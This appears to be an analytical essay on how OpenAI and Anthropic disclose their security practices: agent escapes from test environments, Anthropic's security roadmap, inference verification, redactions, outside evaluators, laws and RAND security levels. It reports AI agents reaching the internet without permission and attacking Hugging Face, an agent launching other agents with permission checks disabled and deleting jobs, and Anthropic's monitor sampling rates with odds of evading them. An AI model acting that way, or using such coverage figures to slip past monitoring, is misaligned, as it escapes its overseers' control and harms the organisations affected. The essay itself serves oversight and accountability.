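Accounts of failure can also include staff mistakes, which architecture articles leave out. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to an evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant the first team's observation was. An alert exposed the activity on July 19, eleven days after agents had regained internet access.

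Some of OpenAI's detection worked, but the people who received the warnings didn't act on them strongly enough. Another lab could respond by deciding in advance who has the authority to stop a test, a lesson it wouldn't have learned from a network diagram.

Having two accounts also helps, because a lab that had read only OpenAI's might look for flaws in its software and never check its contractors' settings. In *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler called the two disclosures "a helpful comparison", though it didn't think they established an industry pattern. By November, CyberScoop was also listing Google and Meta among the companies whose models had escaped from tests.

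A company's first account may be wrong or incomplete. On July 30, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). A month later, it blamed operational security and two alignment problems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked outside researchers to examine only the period from July 7 to 13. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own word, although the company had little reason to invent something that reflects badly on it.

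Anthropic had more opportunity than OpenAI to keep its incidents private. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on its systems when OpenAI came forward, whereas the organizations Anthropic's models had reached hadn't detected anything. But Anthropic still had to warn those organizations, and any of them could have disclosed what happened.

### What attackers learn

The technical report came out 36 days after OpenAI's first announcement, which gave the company time to contain the incident and start replacing the weak parts of its systems. OpenAI had privately reported one of the software flaws to the product's maker on July 6, ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack. A fix for that flaw could protect the maker's other customers even if no one published an account of the attack.

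The report is still more specific than the 2024 article. It names a product and describes flaws in it, which could help someone attack a company that hasn't updated the same software. The broader technique of using a shared service to get around network controls will stay useful to attackers for longer, but skilled intruders already knew it.

Unfinished repairs may interest someone planning an attack on OpenAI more. A reader in late August could infer that the company didn't yet have its planned tool for quickly halting evaluations everywhere. That information stops being useful to an attacker once the tool works. OpenAI could have waited until then to publish, but other labs would have learned the lessons later.

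OpenAI was also more open about detection than in 2024, when it withheld the details. It now mentions sensors on individual machines, detection based on traffic volume, and "deception-based tripwires", which are decoys that set off an alarm when touched. An intruder who knows there are decoys has to be suspicious of every password they find, so the disclosure probably helps OpenAI more than the intruder as long as the locations stay secret.

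An account of a failure can expose other organizations' defenses, while a design article mostly exposes its publisher's own. OpenAI's report describes weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems as well as its own. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organizations whose systems its models had entered. Delangue, however, wanted the details of the attack on Hugging Face released, ITPro reported.

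## Anthropic's public security goals and its prototype research environment

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists what the company still intends to do, mostly with target dates, whereas architecture articles and incident reports describe what a company has already done. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, requires the roadmap and calls its goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic grades its own progress. It records each change in a dated public log, usually with a reason, and archives the old wording, so readers can compare what Anthropic planned with what it later reported. The log had twelve entries by October 19, 2026.

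### Two long-range projects

Anthropic expects that the world's best-resourced attackers may one day target it, and it calls its projects exploring unusual defenses against them "moonshot R&D". In February, it listed seven candidates and promised to start one to three projects by April 1. The candidates included a study of running all model development inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) and a trial in which even researchers would send requests to a model without access to its weights. Anthropic chose another candidate, the mock research environment, and added inference verification, which wasn't on the list.

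| Log entry (2026) | Mock research environment | Inference verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2 | Inventory of components and a first estimate of costs and timelines, due May 15 | Prototype due September 30 |
| May 5 | Due date moved to September 30 | No change |
| July 29 | Typing error in the due date corrected | No change |
| October 19 | "Broadly achieved" in substance | Achieved, and renamed from "provable inference" |

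Because of a small typing error, Anthropic's May page gave September 15 in the goal's heading and September 30 in the log. Anthropic changed the heading to September 30 in July.

Anthropic announced the May postponement ten days before the deadline, explaining that it wanted the same people to speed up a broader effort to harden its systems. It also wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. The company still planned to finish the first phase, hoping for "a more confident and grounded view".

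### What an isolated research environment would require

An *air-gapped* network has no connection to outside networks, so no one can reach it over the internet, even by breaking into an employee's laptop.

AI researchers rely on outside connections throughout the day to download code libraries and datasets, look things up, and get help from AI models that run elsewhere. In an air-gapped environment, someone has to copy in each library, inspect it, and update it when its makers fix security flaws. Any AI assistant has to run on machines inside the environment. Results have to leave through a channel narrow enough that nobody can hide a copy of the model weights in them. Researchers either travel to a secure room or use limited remote connections, which Anthropic calls "green lines", and each of these connections makes the environment less isolated.

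These steps slow research more than most work because research consists of many short experiments whose needs are hard to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experiment takes two hours and that one in four needs something new from outside. The average time per experiment doubles to four hours if approval takes an eight-hour working day, but rises only to two and a quarter hours if approval takes one hour. The delay therefore depends heavily on how fast the inspections are, and a company has to try the arrangement to find out.

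In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test the effect on productivity. It had also examined the systems that would take longest to adapt for work behind an air gap, listed the controls it would need, and begun putting some of them into its real systems.

The prototype "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls", although the project's description had included them since February. Physical security matters more once the network is closed, because a spy then has to carry something out of the building or recruit someone who can. Guards, searches and a ban on phones also take up researchers' time, so a test without them probably underestimates how much an environment built to stop spies would slow the work.

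Anthropic did not quantify the loss of productivity or say whether the prototype had changed the company's view of isolated networks, which is what an outsider would most want to know after reading the May entry. The closest it came was a plan to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". Inference is easier to isolate than research because the program changes less often and mostly just takes in and returns text. The plan has no date, and the October list of goals has no separate entry for an isolated research environment.

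### Checking which model produced an answer

The second project addresses an attacker who wants to alter a model instead of stealing it. Someone who got into the inference servers could replace the weights with a modified version, or change the model's replies before they reach the user. The replies might still look competent. If an altered model were writing Anthropic's code, for example, the attacker could use it to sabotage the company's work.

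One defense is to sign the text. The sending system uses a secret key to compute a short code from the tokens, and the receiving system checks the code. If anyone has changed a token in between, the check fails. Anthropic has rolled out signing on all of its internal token traffic and reported that the checks had caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". This is modest evidence that the checks can detect faults nobody planted. It doesn't show whether the system could stop an intruder who controlled the signing machine, because that machine would put a valid signature on false text.

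Anthropic therefore also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. It runs on production inference, though the log has no explanation of how it works. There are at least two known ways to do such a check.

The method that needs less computation, described in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), records compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations while the model writes. A checker with a copy of the model can later confirm the fingerprints using a fraction of the original computation. The fingerprints tolerate the small differences that can arise when two machines running the same model round numbers differently. A developer can use this method internally, but an outsider without the weights can't check the fingerprints.

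Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype cryptographic proof system built with outside academics. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of its weights, then sends with each reply a proof that those weights produced it. The customer can check the proof without learning anything about the weights.

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for FlashProve's test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 72 to 94 times the normal GPU cost of running the model.

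At that cost, a company could prove only a sample of replies. Checking one in a thousand at random would add roughly 7 to 9 percent to the computing bill. An attacker who altered a thousand replies would have about a 63% chance of being caught, but one who altered a single important reply would almost certainly go undetected. None of these methods helps if someone tampered with the weights before the company took the fingerprint.

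Anthropic published FlashProve's code, so outsiders can test it, unlike the internal prototype. Pogorelec notes that they would have to check by hand whether the technical paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match, because the team doesn't promise that they do.

Anthropic's April goal was a technique for "reliably, provably" signing outputs. In October, Anthropic dropped the word "provable" in the same log entry that reported success. It wrote that its original aim was confidence in the token stream, which it could reach in several ways, and that the old name suggested too narrow an approach. Anthropic does not seem to have weakened the goal much, because the April version asked for a prototype that ties outputs to specific weights and Anthropic reported building one. Without a description of the method, though, outsiders cannot tell how strong the tie is.

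### The hardening goal for July 2027

Under "Leveling up across the board", the effort that took priority in May, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. In October it added two areas to this goal: the physical security of data centers, which the prototype had mostly left out, and platform security, which usually means protecting a machine's firmware and other low-level software. Both matter more now because Anthropic is building its own data centers and running more *bare-metal* servers, which it controls directly without a cloud company's virtual machines in between.

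Anthropic justifies the long list by writing that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link". That fits awkwardly with a target of completing a strong majority of the items. If the list had forty items that counted equally, Anthropic could finish the thirty easiest and say it had met the target, leaving ten weak links that an attacker would look for.

By January 1, 2027, Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development, with AI models searching them for signs of theft, sabotage or tampering with training, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". The goal is worded as "moving toward" that state, so it will be hard to establish that the company has missed it.

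### Who decides whether Anthropic has met a goal

Anthropic publishes security goals, some of which are much easier for readers to evaluate than others. The best example so far concerns misuse, not infrastructure. Anthropic had promised to develop an internal method for finding *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method was supposed to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. In October, Anthropic reported that it had compared an automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. Outsiders can't rerun the test, but they can see what Anthropic measured and debate whether it was fair.

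The mock research environment is harder to judge. The task due September 30 was an inventory plus a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic reported the inventory and described tests of productivity costs, but didn't mention timelines. On a narrow reading, it did most of what it had promised, and "broadly achieved" is fair. A reader of the full project description would also have expected physical security and green lines. Anthropic's archive lists the project only as "Completed".

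The archive has no label for a missed goal. One alignment goal, due October 1, included thorough adversarial testing of Anthropic's arguments that its models were safe. On October 19, the company wrote that it had done this "not as extensively as we had intended" and marked the goal "Retired". Anthropic disclosed the shortfall openly, but a reader who looked only at the status line would miss it. The dates can also be vague. Anthropic logged the launch of the two long-range projects on April 2, a day after the deadline, without recording when they began.

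The redactions add to the uncertainty. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company must disclose each redaction in its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and aims to justify it briefly, but the policy has no such rule for the roadmap. Full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can compare the public claims with the full text, and employees can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously. Many people inside the company could therefore notice if a goal were falsely marked "Completed", though they might not object much if the label were generous rather than false.

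Anthropic's earlier public plans were more specific. Its policy history (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 list of security controls planned for ASL-3, among them fake model weights to bait intruders and sweeps of its offices for listening devices. The list had no dates and Anthropic called it non-binding, but a reader could check an item such as hardware keys for access to weights against the company's 2025 report, which describes it as a working control. The roadmap's summary of the hardening goal has a date but includes nothing as concrete for a reader to check.

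### Whether goals that can change bind the company

The blogger thezvi found nothing in the roadmap likely to constrain Anthropic in an important way. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "the central principle is trust", since the company can change the roadmap's contents at any time.

Anthropic's policy gives two answers. The first is that if careful developers stop to build protections while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. This explains why Anthropic recommends security at about RAND's SL4 for the whole industry once AI can automate research, but won't promise to reach that level alone. Its own plan for that stage includes completing the long-range projects, so it could meet every goal on the roadmap and still fall short of SL4. The competition argument is a weaker defense of flexible deadlines, because Anthropic says it expects to carry out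 the roadmap's goals whatever its rivals do, and competition wasn't preventing it from finishing an inventory by May 15.

The second answer is that priorities change as a company learns more. The May postponement supports this, because a binding deadline would have kept people working on a study of future defenses when the company thought they could do more good fixing its current ones. Anthropic also says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it can't carry them out, but readers have to rely on its own account of whether it postponed the study for that reason or because its priorities changed.

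Some evidence suggests that the goals drive work. Anthropic put more resources into the hardening goal that spring, around the time it reassigned product engineers to security work. But a company worried about its defenses might have done that without a roadmap. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause that held back the general release of new advanced models in November, but that pause wasn't a roadmap goal.

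Anthropic cites its ASL-3 work as a success, but that work happened under a stricter rule. The policy then required the company to upgrade its safeguards once a model reached certain capabilities, so unfinished security work could delay a product. If Anthropic misses a roadmap goal today, the policy requires it only to discuss the miss in a Risk Report. It is reasonable to expect this weaker penalty to put less pressure on the company.

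Anthropic can also change rules that are stricter than its roadmap goals. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The board must now approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy doesn't require either step for changing a goal on the roadmap.

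## Who can check what the publications leave out

Outsiders see only a redacted version of Anthropic's security goals, but someone they trust can give them better evidence by reading the redacted parts and reporting back. How much that helps depends on what the checker may see, who pays for the work and who can remove passages from the report.

| Kind of check | Who sees the details | Who pays | Who publishes | Who can withhold |
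| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's word | Its own staff | The company | The company | The company |
| A penetration test that the company mentions | The testers and the company | Usually the company | The company | The company, which need not give any results |
| A compliance certificate | An auditor, and sometimes customers who agree to confidentiality | The company | The auditor issues the certificate and the company advertises it | The company, which chooses what the audit covers |
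| A redacted report that a reviewer reads in full | The reviewer, many employees and the board | Varies | The company and the reviewer | The company; the reviewer must also keep confidential details out |
| An evaluator working inside the company | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | Varies; some refuse payment | The evaluator | The company, for confidential information |

### The company's word

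An outsider with no access can sometimes test a claim by reasoning alone. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, starts from Anthropic's commitment to withstand corporate espionage teams. It argues that weights stored on a cloud company's machines can't be more secure than that company is. If the commitment covers spies at the cloud companies, Anthropic has to protect its weights from the people who run the machines, and the author thinks it probably can't.

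The post's author admits that Anthropic's commitment is slightly ambiguous, and showed the company a version of the argument a month or two before posting it. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, left a note on the post. Confidential inference is one way to keep model weights from a cloud company, but outsiders don't know whether Anthropic uses it, so the argument can only show that its conclusion is probably true. Still, nobody could have made the argument if Anthropic hadn't said which attackers it meant to stop.

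### Penetration tests and certificates

A penetration test means little to readers who don't know the conditions of the test. Testers who start outside the network and have two weeks have a much harder job than testers who start with an employee's laptop and have three months. OpenAI's sentence about its unnamed consultancy doesn't give these conditions. The list of planned controls that Anthropic published in October 2024 was a little more specific and included simulated attacks by insiders and through third-party software.

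METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has disclosed more about a test at Anthropic than OpenAI has about its own. One of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for security and for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI did not disclose whether its test found any. Readers still don't know what the vulnerabilities at Anthropic were.

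Certificates are the most familiar kind of outside check. For ISO 27001, an auditor examines how a company manages its information security. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an auditor tests whether chosen controls worked over a period of months. Both involve real inspection, but neither tests whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a particular set of files. The company also chooses which systems the audit covers, so a certificate for a chatbot product may not cover the training clusters. Anthropic's 2024 plans mentioned an approach "aligned with" ISO 27001, a claim a company can make without an audit.

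### What Anthropic's Risk Reports disclose about security

Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get a fuller version than the public does. The February edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is about a hundred pages long and includes an appendix of roughly two pages on weight security. The public version omits the preceding appendix entirely, including its title.

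According to a practitioner's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its model weights. Two-party approval, hardware keys and limits on outgoing data were already public. The list also includes restrictions on where cloud storage can be located and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't identify which six. Any control on the list is therefore more likely than not to have a hidden caveat, and readers can't tell whether that caveat is a minor exception or a serious weakness.

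Anthropic was surprisingly open about how much of its models' internal activity it monitors. It checks a quarter of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. If the sampling is random, a model that took 100 harmful actions in that second category would have about an 18% chance of having at least one checked. An intruder could use these figures, much as a thief could use the threshold of a bandwidth alarm. Anthropic withheld the simple ways to switch the monitoring off, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. These redactions are therefore aimed at AI models as well as human attackers.

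The August report also discloses failures in access control. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. The key gave them access for about two weeks to models including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The contractors didn't access any model weights, and Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out.

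A larger gap, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Around 50,000 people, vetted only by the contractors' employers, could use models without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Outsiders could not have discovered the gap from the company's descriptions of its safeguards, and apparently nobody inside the company noticed it for eleven months.

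In another incident, an employee's AI agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, on a cluster that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this, so even an outside reviewer with full access would have had no record to check.

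### Anthropic's rules for redaction and review

Anthropic gives four reasons for redacting a Risk Report: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The public-safety reason covers information that "could be exploited to cause harm", which fits most security details. The policy introduces the list with "include but are not limited to", so Anthropic can redact for other reasons. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic applied a slightly stricter test to commercial secrets, removing them where disclosure was "not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It also asked METR and an internal team whether the redactions were appropriate.

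An outside review of the full report is compulsory only when the models have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the report is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the trust can each decide that a report meets this definition.

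In such a review, Anthropic may withhold text from reviewers only for legal reasons. Reviewers must assess whether each public redaction was justified and whether any mattered to a disagreement. The trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish anything except confidential information.

These are good terms, though Anthropic wrote them with dangerous model behavior in mind. The policy requires reviewers to be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but that expertise alone doesn't qualify someone to judge a network. The policy also allows different reviewers for different sections, so Anthropic could have a security firm review the security appendix.

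The trust can also ask for a review when the policy doesn't require one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust hadn't done so for the August edition and thought it should next time. Anthropic did have one of its own models, Mythos 5, check the draft for omissions and excessive redaction. The model took 24 minutes and could search internal messages, documents and code, which is wider access than most human reviewers get. But Anthropic built the model and chose its instructions, and The Next Web reports that the review opened with an acknowledgment of the conflict of interest.

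### What METR found that readers could not

METR has read fuller versions of several of these reports. For the February edition, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It had more access for the August edition and used it to challenge a public statement by Anthropic.

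The dispute was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because the company's policy has a threshold at twice the normal rate of progress. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

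In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Only someone who had read both the public and nonpublic versions could have pointed out the omission.

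METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central question instead of Anthropic's. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

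Preparing for an outside check can also uncover mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched for test runs in which Claude had reached the internet, but it missed a set of transcripts. It found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone undetected for about seven months. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. In a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress had complained that one of the previously known incidents went undetected for about three months.

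### Do the evaluators inside the companies check infrastructure?

In October 2026, METR's work at Anthropic became more permanent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic's reason for using evaluators, which supporters of auditing also give, is that some safety information has to stay confidential. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. METR publishes the results, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

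A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own assignment:

| Organization | What it examines | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
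| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a public report |

These terms leave OpenAI a good deal of control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the details. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

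Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the pilot's funding and restrictions. The nonprofit takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves the embedded staff and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive.

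None of the four assignments at OpenAI covers whether a thief could copy the weights. Apollo, METR and Transluce will examine how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors catch misbehavior. No one has announced plans to check who can approve access to the weights, or to try to get data past the egress controls. METR's published work at Anthropic has the same emphasis, though the three-week test of monitoring and security systems is a partial exception. Anthropic also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm with a large security business. Accenture is the most likely of these evaluators to have the skills for an infrastructure audit.

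Model behavior and infrastructure security have become harder to separate since the incidents of July 2026. A monitor that catches a model misusing its permissions is a security control against an insider. If METR finds that OpenAI's monitor misses such behavior, it has found a weakness in infrastructure security. But METR still won't know whether a person with a stolen login could get past the same defenses.

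When evaluators work on the company's own devices, the confidential files never have to leave the building, which reduces the risk of leaks. The company can also see what its evaluators are looking at.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure *unreleased* model weights against theft and tampering. A general description is enough. Anthropic addresses such laws in a separate compliance framework, which Anthropic (2026) lists alongside its voluntary policy.

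SB 53 lets a developer redact whatever is "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets, the frontier developer's cybersecurity, public safety" or national security, or to comply with other laws. A company must still describe its defenses, but the cybersecurity exception lets it remove any details that would weaken them. It has to state "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as it safely can, and keep the removed text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the published and unredacted versions.

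The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a large developer follows its framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a company that lost its best model to a foreign state might have nothing to report under the act.

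New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments brought it close to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. In its security chapter, signatories agree to state which attackers their defenses should stop. They publish summaries of their safety framework and model reports only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out anything that would undermine their defenses or reveal "sensitive commercial information".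 The EU's AI Office gets much fuller documents. Signatories must also tell it within five days about serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

A government agency can thus review the full text. Anthropic's June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal that is not law, would set up something similar in the United States. Companies would describe their security publicly "at a general level" and give an agency detailed documents on request. They would also tell the agency what kinds of weakness penetration tests had found and whether they had fixed them. They would have to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days. To stop companies from picking lenient evaluators, the agency could rate evaluators and assign them at random.

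### Can a private check replace publication?

A reviewer can tell the public something useful even when the design is unpublished. They could inspect a company's defenses confidentially and announce that, in their judgment, an ordinary criminal group could not steal the weights. They could use RAND's levels to make that judgment clearer. This would be better evidence than OpenAI's 2024 article, which gives much more detail but has no outside confirmation.

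METR could have given its own estimate even if Anthropic had said nothing, but it could catch the missing uncertainty in Anthropic's August report only because the company had published a sentence to compare with its private estimate. Published claims are also subject to California's ban on misleading statements, and they make it harder for a company to lower a standard quietly. Outsiders noticed that Anthropic had narrowed its definition of insiders in May 2025 because both versions of the policy were public.

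The published claim can be short, as long as it is specific enough to be proved false. "Every access to the weights requires a second person's approval" reveals little to a thief, and an evaluator can check it against the access records. A claim of "industry-leading security" is too vague to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company granted 2,000 access requests in a year, 20 of them without a second approver. An evaluator who examined 100 requests at random would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one violation, and about a 96% chance with 300. The evaluator could publish the result without naming any system or employee.

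An outside reviewer could check the ten controls in Anthropic's August report this way. After reading the six hidden caveats, the reviewer could say whether any of them made the public list misleading, without revealing what they were. Anthropic asks for almost exactly this in its own rules for outside reviews. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published such a review of its weight security. The assessments that put both companies at or below SL3 reached the public through a newspaper.

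But a reviewer who checked only published claims would miss a lot. The open internet connection in Irregular's test environment and the missing filters for Anthropic's contractors were both in places that Anthropic's security descriptions didn't cover. Evaluators need freedom to look beyond the claims they came to check. At OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

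## Whether company write-ups have become shared standards

A common standard for all companies would make outside evaluators' work easier. Anthropic and OpenAI both made proposals for the whole industry before any such standard existed, and since 2024 researchers and a US government agency have begun drafting some. If publishing contributes to standards, the companies' ideas should appear in these drafts, ideally with some indication of their source.

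### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

In its July 2023 post, Anthropic asked the industry to adopt multi-party authorization and secure software development. Multi-party authorization stops one person from reaching the model weights alone, but a program that handles the weights can reach them without anyone's approval. Secure software development is meant to make that program trustworthy, for example by having several people review its code and tracking where each outside component came from.

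The six measures in OpenAI's May 2024 article went further, and OpenAI wrote that they would require research and investment. The most technical is trusted computing for AI accelerators, which extends the protection of a trusted execution environment (TEE) from the main processor to the GPU. Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity, so a developer could encrypt model weights for a specific group of GPUs. Someone who stole the encrypted weights couldn't run the model on other GPUs, even identical ones.

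OpenAI's second measure combines network and tenant isolation. Network isolation lets the most sensitive systems run without any connection to the internet. OpenAI called "airgap" an "underspecified term" for this, because somebody still needs access to manage the machines. Tenant isolation separates the customers, or tenants, who rent parts of the same infrastructure from a cloud company. It should stop an attacker who has broken into one tenant's systems from reaching another's weights. It should also keep tenants' weights out of reach of the cloud company's engineers and anyone who has bribed them or stolen their logins.

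OpenAI listed familiar protections for data centers, such as guards, two-person rules and a ban on carrying storage devices in or out. It also wanted research on remote "kill switches" that would cut off a data center or wipe its data after a break-in. Such a switch would need strong protection, since a saboteur could use it to stop a training run.

OpenAI also called for audits designed for AI, because existing audits such as SOC 2 don't address AI's particular problems. It expected some of the new rules to come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and had a seat on the executive committee of the alliance's AI Safety Initiative. The alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* now include a check on whether a company's audit policies cover retraining and automated model updates. OpenAI could have influenced such rules through its committee seat without publishing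 anything.

The remaining measures are resilience and AI for cyber defense, in which models search through more security data than human analysts could read. OpenAI used "resilience" to mean defense in depth and continued research into ways around all of its proposals.

### How RAND built its list of controls

RAND announced its report on securing model weights on May 30, 2024, 27 days after OpenAI's article. RAND had published an interim version in 2023, so OpenAI's article probably came too late to influence the final report much.

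RAND began by listing 38 ways to steal weights, most of which someone had already used against real systems. Experts then scored each attack from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for the attackers at each of the five security levels. RAND placed the defense against an attack at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the attacks were probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for security level 3 (SL3) might never consider them.

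Some of RAND's main recommendations are organizational. At SL2, a company gathers its copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because one forgotten copy can make every other control useless. At SL3, it reduces the number of people with access and requires the rest to use the weights through software that makes copying difficult. It also hires an elite outside team to attack its systems and gives them the design and code. SL4 adds confidential computing and a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave. For defense in depth, RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

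RAND's list includes both of Anthropic's 2023 proposals. Multi-party authorization appears at SL3. At SL2, RAND asks companies to follow the Secure Software Development Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Some of the experts thought the weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some called extremely useful and others called ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that it wasn't ready for production.

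In July 2026, RAND applied the same approach to training methods and other know-how, listing 44 attacks and proposing a separate five-level scale.

### The SL5 draft

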